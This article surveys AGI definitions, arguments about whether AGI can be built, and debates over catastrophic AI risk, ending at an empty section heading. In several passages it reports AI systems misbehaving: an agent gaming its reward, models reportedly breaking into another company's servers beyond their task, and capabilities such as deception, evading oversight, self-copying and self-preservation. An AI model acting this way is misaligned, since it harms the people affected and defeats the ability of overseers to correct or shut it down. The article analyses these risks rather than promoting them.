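# Artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk: whether it can be built and whether it should be the main worry

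## The two questions in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Several companies say they aim to build it. Some researchers, including some at those companies, believe it could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Others think this fear is premature or misdirected. The disagreement covers two questions. The first is whether anyone can build AGI, and how soon. The second is whether AGI should be people's main worry about AI, ahead of specialised systems and people who misuse existing models. Public argument tends to treat these as one question, so someone who doubts that AGI is near can seem to be dismissing all of AI's dangers, and a warning about any of those dangers can seem like a prediction of AGI.

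### Kinds of AI system

Specialised AI, also called narrow AI, works in one domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. A specialised system can be far better than any person at its task. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess.

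General-purpose models handle many kinds of tasks. The best known are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same model can draft a contract, fix a program and explain a chemistry paper, but not every definition of AGI would count it as one. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of leading models "jagged" because a model that answered expert-level science questions might still miscount the objects in a picture.

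An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, with little supervision. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, whereas an agent running on the same model might open files, browse the web, write and run programs, and hand parts of the job to other agents.

Bengio and colleagues use the term AGI only for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". That is a stricter test than "most intellectual work", and forecasts could differ by years depending on which is used. Superintelligence exceeds both standards. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligent machine as one that thinks far better than people in almost every field that matters.

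How these terms are defined can influence the debate. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It also cites research finding that AI researchers tend to prefer definitions based on technical function, while policymakers tend to prefer ones based on likeness to human performance, and that the policymakers' preference may tilt policy towards future threats.

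### Kinds of harm

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The system may work exactly as its makers intended. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Brookings gives the example of a racing game in which developers rewarded an agent for points, expecting it to win races, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead.

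Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems. Misalignment makes it more likely, but either can occur without the other. The racing agent was misaligned, but nobody lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could instruct a capable system to escape oversight, which would be both misuse and loss of control. They also describe a passive version, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

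According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a combination of its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later, Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. The agents had gone beyond their task, although some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails. These incidents would count as loss of control only if nobody had a clear path to stopping the agents.

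Harms also differ in size. A catastrophic risk is a risk of sudden or cumulative harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing its power over its future. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished the two by whether humanity could recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but "endurable" in this sense. Misuse of AI could be an existential risk as well as a catastrophic one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, think that engineered pandemics could threaten human existence, and they also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. A government might secure one by using perfectly obedient AI for surveillance and censorship.

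### Four positions

If a company built an AGI next year and it did exactly what its owners told it to do, that would settle whether AGI can be built. It would leave open whether AGI should be the main worry, since the danger would then lie with whoever gave the orders. If AGI never comes, someone could still use a less capable system to help make a pathogen or to cripple a power grid. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell drew a related distinction in 2014, in a passage that Brookings quotes. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

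The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways. Some people inside the industry hold the starkest view, that AGI can be built and should be the main worry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

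| Can anyone build AGI soon? | What should people fear most? | Nearest representative |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, escaping control | Evan Hubinger, as reported by Axios |
| Yes, or something close to it | People who use powerful AI to kill or to dominate | Hendrycks and colleagues, on malicious use |
| Not for a long time, or never | More urgent harms, from which AGI is a distraction | Brookings |
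| Unclear, or the term is too vague to say | General-purpose AI, whether or not it ever counts as AGI | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

The fit is loose in places. Hendrycks and colleagues call the empowerment of malicious actors "one of the most severe threats humanity will face in the coming decades", but they don't rank it above or below "rogue AIs". Someone who expects AGI soon and puts misuse clearly first must also believe that developers will probably manage to make very capable systems obey. Without that belief, expecting AGI soon is at least as much a reason to fear rogue AI as to fear misuse.

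Brookings argues that AGI is a poor priority almost entirely because "there is still plenty of time". It accepts that a superintelligent system with badly specified goals would be extremely dangerous, and that developers will have to face the problem eventually. Its evidence in July 2025 was that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of a technician. That evidence is now out of date. By September 2026 Axios was describing great leaps within a single year in the autonomy of AI systems and in their ability to speed up AI research. A reader who accepted the 2025 argument should therefore now give AGI a higher priority. The same reasoning would not apply to someone who thought AGI was impossible in principle or would be easy to control.

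The position in the bottom row is the least dramatic and perhaps the hardest to refute. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could stall, continue or accelerate sharply, and they do not predict that AGI is far off. They base their assessment on general-purpose AI rather than AGI, even when they discuss loss of control. The abilities they list as relevant to that risk include deception, evasion of oversight, autonomous action and self-copying to new machines. A system could have all of these and still be poor at much of what skilled people do, so the arrival of AGI would be the wrong signal to wait for.

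### How AGI came to dominate the debate

People worried about machines taking control before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually do so, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within ten years. The debate is still organised around an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was hopeful. He held that human survival depends on building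 the machine early, and thought it would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge (1993), a novelist and computer scientist, quoted the passage at length in *Technological Singularity* and drew a darker conclusion. He thought that nobody could reliably confine such a machine, and named human extinction as one possible result. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

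The name came later. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. The book appeared in 2005, and Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the research field from it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls learning only afterwards that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. He concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. For this small community AGI was mainly a research goal. Those who studied human extinction ranked other risks higher. In 2002 Bostrom tentatively placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among causes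 of sudden extinction, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living.

Bostrom brought the two lines together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that superintelligence would probably follow soon after human-level AI, that almost any final goal would give such a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources, and that people would find it very hard to control. AGI now mattered as the step before superintelligence. In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentions neither AGI nor any mechanism, so people from more than one row of the table could sign it. The general public took notice in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned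 from Anthropic in a post that drew more than 110 million views, by Axios' count. Coxon accused the leading companies of racing to "self-improving superintelligence", a newer name for Good's machine.

### What an answer would take

Answering the feasibility question requires a definition of AGI, because the same evidence can put AGI close under one definition and far off under another. Someone who expects AGI soon needs a measure of progress that tracks the abilities in the definition, and a reason to think that present methods, or methods within reach, can produce the abilities still missing. A forecast that ignores how much AI speeds up its own development may predict AGI years too late. A sceptic has to name an obstacle that newer systems have not already overcome. Showing that AGI is impossible is much harder than showing that it is distant, because it takes an argument that rules out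 every method, including those nobody has tried.

The priority question requires comparing risks, which can be done without certainty about AGI. Bostrom recalls that before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but given what people knew then, it was a risk, and they were right to treat it as one. On Bostrom's account, a risk ranks higher when it has a substantial probability that human action can change, and when it would affect more people or affect them more severely. Bengio and colleagues say the probability of losing control depends on three conditions: systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. Someone who ranks AGI first should be able to explain why generality makes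 all three conditions more likely to hold at once.

Someone who ranks misuse first must instead show how much more harm people can do with an AI system than with other available means, and whether humanity could recover from it. Calling AGI a distraction also requires evidence that attention to AGI draws money and effort away from work on other dangers. This is far from obvious, since some work serves both purposes. Brookings itself suggests that research on the misalignment of today's models may offer clues about how to control the systems it regards as remote.

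## What counts as general intelligence

Every definition of AGI compares a machine with people, and definitions differ mainly in how they make that comparison. Aguilera Briones points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions.

### Outperforming people at paid work

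The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must do better than people, not just match them, and must do so without close supervision. The charter does not explain how to measure "most". Counting hours worked would give a lot of weight to caring, building, cleaning and driving, while counting wages would favour law, finance and software. The definition also does not exclude physical work, so on a literal reading a system that outperformed everyone at desk work could still fall short.

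OpenAI has described AGI in different ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that a system with no body could meet even if it could not do physical work such as plumbing. OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects that approach because narrow technologies such as the iPhone have earned billions without being intelligent. By 2026 OpenAI was giving the term less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

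The economic definition concerns something people care about, and a company can't meet it by training a model to pass a test. Its weakness is that the evidence may come late, because cost, law, habit or customers' wishes may keep an employer from using a system that could do the job. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, separates what a system can do (capability), where people use it (deployment) and how far society changes as a result (social transformation). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly note that to transform a society, a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. Experts seem to have a gap like this in mind when they predict in surveys that machines will be able to do every task decades before they take over every occupation.

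For catastrophic risk, capability can matter long before the other two. A system that one company runs on its own servers might be dangerous before it has any measurable effect on employment.

### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. The two lowest levels are "No AI" and "Emerging". A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI.

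*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the grid in which a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. Most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent AGI level, where a system matches the median skilled adult at most such tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the systems of around 2024 were only Emerging AGI on this scheme.

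The grid lets people describe progress without declaring whether AGI has arrived. But it divides performance much more finely than breadth, which has only two categories, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of breadth instead. The phrase "most tasks" also requires a list of tasks, and reasonable people would write different lists.

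Google DeepMind has since tried to make general intelligence more measurable. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. People and machines would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions, and each machine would receive a percentile for each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the people tested, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost any of them.

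The human sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education. This group is easier to match than the grid's skilled adults, but the system has to succeed on every faculty instead of on most tasks. The method also needs good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing ones. The profiles they used to illustrate the method were hypothetical.

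### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". They score this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together. One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and based their own ten on the rest. Each of the ten contributes up to 10 percentage points to the score, and 100% means AGI.

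| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

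The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and none of the gain came from long-term memory or speed. Neither model scored any points on the storage tests, which involve tasks such as recalling what a user discussed yesterday or continuing to apply a correction from last week. Both also scored none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

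In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, took its frontier model's scores from the original table. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and doesn't show how far the best systems of late 2026 are from 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with no long-term memory storage, and so a kind of amnesia, could still score 90%. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

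Researchers disagree about whether workarounds should count. Developers make up for missing memory by giving a model very long inputs, and for unreliable recall by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality, and they expect long inputs to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will actually use. They concede that this is a bit like calling someone more intelligent for owning a calculator. That is a serious drawback for a psychologist, but the whole system is the right thing to measure for someone worried about catastrophe, since a break-in does the same damage whether the attacker remembered the password or looked it up. Testing the whole system will also reveal whether the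 workarounds fail on long tasks.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In the February 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego answered yes. They began with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then removed requirements that they think people impose only on machines. In their view, an AGI can have gaps in its knowledge and make mistakes, as every person does, and it need not work like a brain or outdo the best humans.

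Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and his co-authors used. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in Turing's test. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make. Chen's group judged that leading models had passed the first two. Johnson also cites a March 2025 study at the same university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

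Their main argument is about fairness. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their point that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge people by what they say and do, and credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they say has always been central to the idea of AGI. Capraro adds, in a summary reproduced in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), that entirely different processes can produce the same output. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind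 because of what it does, not what it is made of.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in a comment on Daily Nous that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers. In principle, a huge look-up table with a stored answer to every possible typed question would pass any test taken at a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also know that the person has a human brain and isn't secretly using a phone. He concludes that treating the same behaviour differently when it comes from a computer is not bias.

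That may be right about the word "intelligence", but it has little bearing on how dangerous a system is. A look-up table that gave correct instructions for shutting down a power grid would be as harmful as an intelligent adviser who gave the same ones.

The fairness argument also has a more practical problem. Human abilities tend to occur together, so a few exam results are good evidence of a person's other abilities. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5, however, scored full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage. So even if behaviour is all that counts, judging a machine's general intelligence can take more evidence than judging a person's.

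Chen and his co-authors also separate intelligence from autonomy. They accept that models do not form independent goals as people do, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objected that forming new goals in unfamiliar situations might be part of general intelligence. If Chen and his co-authors are right, a system can be an AGI without ever acting on its own initiative, so we could infer little about loss of control from the arrival of AGI in their sense. They treat the growing autonomy of AI systems as a separate and urgent matter.

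### One model, several verdicts

Whether a model with uneven abilities is an AGI depends on the definition. Such a model might prove new results in research mathematics, as leading models did in 2026, but be worse than experienced people at open-ended judgment, such as deciding which of several vague projects deserves a year's work. It might also perform badly at controlling a robot.

| Definition | What decides the case | Is it AGI? |
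|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Whether physical work counts, and how much desk work the model can do better than people without supervision | No if physical work counts fully; otherwise unclear |
| "Levels of AGI" grid | Whether poor judgment spoils most non-physical tasks or only some | Competent AGI if only some; Emerging AGI if most |
| Ten-ability score | Memory, hallucinations, vision, hearing and speed | Not until it reaches 100% |
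| Ten faculties against a human sample | Whether its judgment is worse than that of ordinary adults, or only worse than that of experts | It could beat the median on all ten and still miss the 99th percentile |
| The *Nature* claim | Broad competence, with allowance for errors and for having no body | Yes |
| "All or almost all cognitive tasks", as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Whether open-ended judgment is a large enough exception | Probably not |

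The ten-ability score gives the oddest result. Its mathematics tests run from arithmetic to calculus, so a model that settles an open problem earns no more for mathematics than GPT-5 did. The score has no category for judgment, and the nearest items, planning and adapting to feedback, are worth one point each. Physical skill earns nothing. The model's mathematical ability, judgment and physical skill therefore hardly affect its score. It could fail for an unrelated reason, such as slow reactions to images, or reach 100% and still be a poor judge of which projects to pursue.

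Under the grid, the verdict depends more on how much skilled work involves judgment than on the AI itself. The model is competent at most tasks without judgment if judgment is a separate activity that senior people do now and then, but it is competent at rather little if judgment is part of nearly everything skilled people do. Two people who have had different jobs could therefore watch the same demonstration and disagree about the verdict.

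Aguilera Briones carried out a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The grid and the ten-ability score did not, and neither did the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The claim could not be judged by the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the ratings carry limited weight. Even so, the definitions measure different things, and a better model can do well on one while barely improving on another.

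### Whether to keep the word

Some critics conclude that the term should be dropped. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, has called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". His December 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* is titled *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. The term could distort governance if a law or contract takes effect when AGI arrives, because whoever controls the definition would then decide the date. Aguilera Briones notes that the choice of definition can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

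The term has too many meanings, and the model above counts as general intelligence under some of them but not others. Calling the term meaningless overstates this problem, which a speaker can avoid by saying which meaning is intended.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed case, naming six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Among them is the "Illusion of Consensus", the false impression that people who use the same word share a goal. "Supercharging Bad Science" happens when a goal is so vague that almost any result seems to support it, and researchers present an engineering demonstration as a test of a theory. "Presuming Value-Neutrality" means treating intelligence as purely technical when, like health, it involves judgments about what is desirable.

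They use "Goal Lottery" to describe goals that win through luck or incentives instead of merit, and give OpenAI's economic definition and the pursuit of top benchmark scores as examples. "Generality Debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They count eight different notions of generality in machine learning, and cite research showing that most papers that depend on the idea never define it. The last trap, "Normalized Exclusion", concerns who takes part in setting goals, and they propose bringing in more disciplines and communities.

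This is a strong argument against AGI as a research goal but a much weaker one against worrying about AGI, because a company can pursue a badly chosen goal and still build something dangerous on the way. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept that contested terms, such as privacy and fairness, can be useful.

Defenders of the term can add that a vague threshold may still mark a real danger. Parents can't say exactly how deep a pond must be to be unsafe for a small child, but they still have good reason to keep the child away from the deep end. Chen and his co-authors similarly write that people recognise clear cases of intelligence "without needing exact boundaries". If AI systems became more dangerous as they became more general, the term "AGI" would be a useful warning even without an agreed definition.

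AI abilities improve unevenly, so a system could be far from general and already have the one ability that matters for catastrophic risk. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. "Self-Sustaining AI" could acquire resources and defend its own existence indefinitely, and "Recursive AI" could do all the work of developing better AI without human help.

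Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes dropping the term "AGI" and talking about effects instead. Using the list above, we could replace "When will AGI arrive?" with narrower questions, such as when AI will be able to run a cyberattack from start to finish, each with its own evidence and date. But if "effects" means harm that has already happened, any warning would come too late. To be useful in advance, the new terms have to describe what a system could cause if someone released it, stole it or lost control of it.

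## Arguments that general AI cannot be built, or not this way

Some sceptics think no computer could ever have general intelligence, while others think a computer could, but not through the methods behind today's models. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, lists these claims separately, with "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical objections and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" among the objections about priorities. Nobody ever needs to prepare for AGI if it is impossible, but if it needs a new method, people have more time to prepare, and how much more depends on how hard the method is to find.

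### Knowledge nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument that computers cannot have human intelligence. The RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he submitted the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and opposed publishing it. After its release, it became the most requested report in RAND's history, according to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020).

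Dreyfus argued that much of human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot state it. Fjelland takes an example from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and stays upright by riding along a series of small curves. For a given angle of lean, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not make them better cyclists. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought expertise in general works this way. In their view, beginners follow explicit rules but experts mostly don't, and experts who try to spell out what they are doing slip back to a lower level of skill. The AI programs Dreyfus was criticising consisted of explicit rules, so programmers could not give them expert knowledge that nobody could state.

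Neural networks undermined Dreyfus's claim that computers cannot handle tacit knowledge, the kind people cannot put into words. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs from examples, without anyone listing the differences. Expert Go players often can't say more about a position than that it has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to beat them. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo showed computers can handle tacit knowledge, and relies instead on another of Dreyfus's claims, that computers "are not in the world". A Go board is an idealised world with fixed rules, whereas people grow up in a culture and handle its objects. On this view, nobody could have the concept of a hammer or a chair without that experience. Fjelland adds that computers cannot deal with cause and effect because they cannot intervene in the world.

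The point about intervention is the weakest part of the argument, because it describes how people used most computers in 2020, not a limit on computers. An agent can change a program, run it and see what breaks, and a robot can push a cup off a table. The point about culture is harder to answer, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a machine's understanding of hammers may always differ from a carpenter's. That doesn't settle whether the machine could design a better hammer or run the company that sells them, which is the question that matters for AGI.

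The computer scientist Peter Denning has extended the argument to large language models in his book *Turing's Mistake*. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, describes what he calls the representation problem, which is that a computer can only process what someone has encoded in a physical form, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. He cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries and still could not give expert systems enough common sense to be experts. This is good evidence that people cannot write common sense down, but it does little to show that a machine cannot learn it some other way. Denning expects neural networks to develop a tacit knowledge of their own that humans cannot read. If so, machines can hold knowledge that nobody has encoded for them, and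 the barrier he describes is between their understanding and ours. He also thinks networks of agents could cause severe problems without reaching human-level general intelligence, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

Other arguments appeal to the nature of mind. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. This limits all computers, but it gives people an advantage only if human thought can do what no algorithm can, as the mathematician Roger Penrose has argued. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) suggests something similar in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He holds that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality. He also thinks that cameras and mechanical limbs would not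 give a machine the hunger, pain and fear that shape human thought. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a machine needs any of this to do skilled work. Klainerman expects machines to increasingly outperform people at tasks "traditionally regarded as measures of intelligence".

### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they do not claim that a thinking machine is impossible in principle. They claim to have proved that making one by learning from human data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. If they are right, the result covers every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

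They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. For each situation, a set of behaviours Bₛ counts as human-like, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia may use any learning method to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

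Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The program must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random picking would. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length of situations, *n*, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. For example, if the margin is 1/n² and situations are 100 bits long, the margin is one in 10,000. If a quarter of all possible behaviours are human-like, a program that gets 25.01% right is then good enough. The method may also fail on many attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

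They then turn to a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone is given samples from a distribution in which each string of *n* bits comes with an answer, 0 or 1. They are told that either some short, efficient program predicts the answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they must say which is true. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

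The proof connects the two problems by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating the strings as situations and the one-bit answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is very probably none.
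5. M has therefore made Perfect-vs-Chance easy. Since Hirahara showed that it is hard, M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. They call any system that seems human-like a "decoy" and say rigorous tests will expose it. They also argue that building the mind one ability at a time would not help, because a quick way to combine the abilities would also be a quick way to solve a problem they consider intractable. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that defends the same position, predicts that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI.

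### Guerzhoy's reply

The second step is flawed because D changes its meaning between the definition of the problem and the proof, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D describes how people behave, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, without contradiction.

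Guerzhoy shows that if D can be anything, the same reasoning also "proves" that no computer could feasibly learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every learnable pattern, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s.

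Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Someone choosing a chess move, for example, nearly always follows the rules of chess. A learning method with a built-in tendency to look for the right kind of structure (an "inductive bias") can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. Letting D be arbitrary therefore makes Ingenia's task harder than real engineering in one way. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make the task easier than real engineering, but because of this added difficulty they cannot conclude that real engineering must be at least as hard.

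A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the artificial problem. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce output that nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and need pen and paper for complicated procedures. A procedure becomes much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps they write down. Without those steps, the task becomes unnatural, like learning to break a code without seeing the key. Many of the algorithms that people carry out also exist as computer code that a model could read.

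Guerzhoy's reply succeeds. The theorem no longer gives a reason to think that AGI is unlearnable, though the reply doesn't show that AGI is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Children are a further reason to doubt that the theorem applies to human behaviour. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child is a computational learner who picks up human behaviour from a limited number of examples, with help from an innate head start. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution needed an enormous amount of search to produce that head start. That may be true, but their theorem doesn't estimate how much search it takes to find a good starting point.

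The theorem also sets a very low bar. A random string of letters is almost never a reply a person would give to a question, so guessing scores close to zero, and chatbots easily do better. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that existing systems fail to meet even this standard once situations are complex enough, but their proof gives no way to tell how complex that is.

### What present methods may lack

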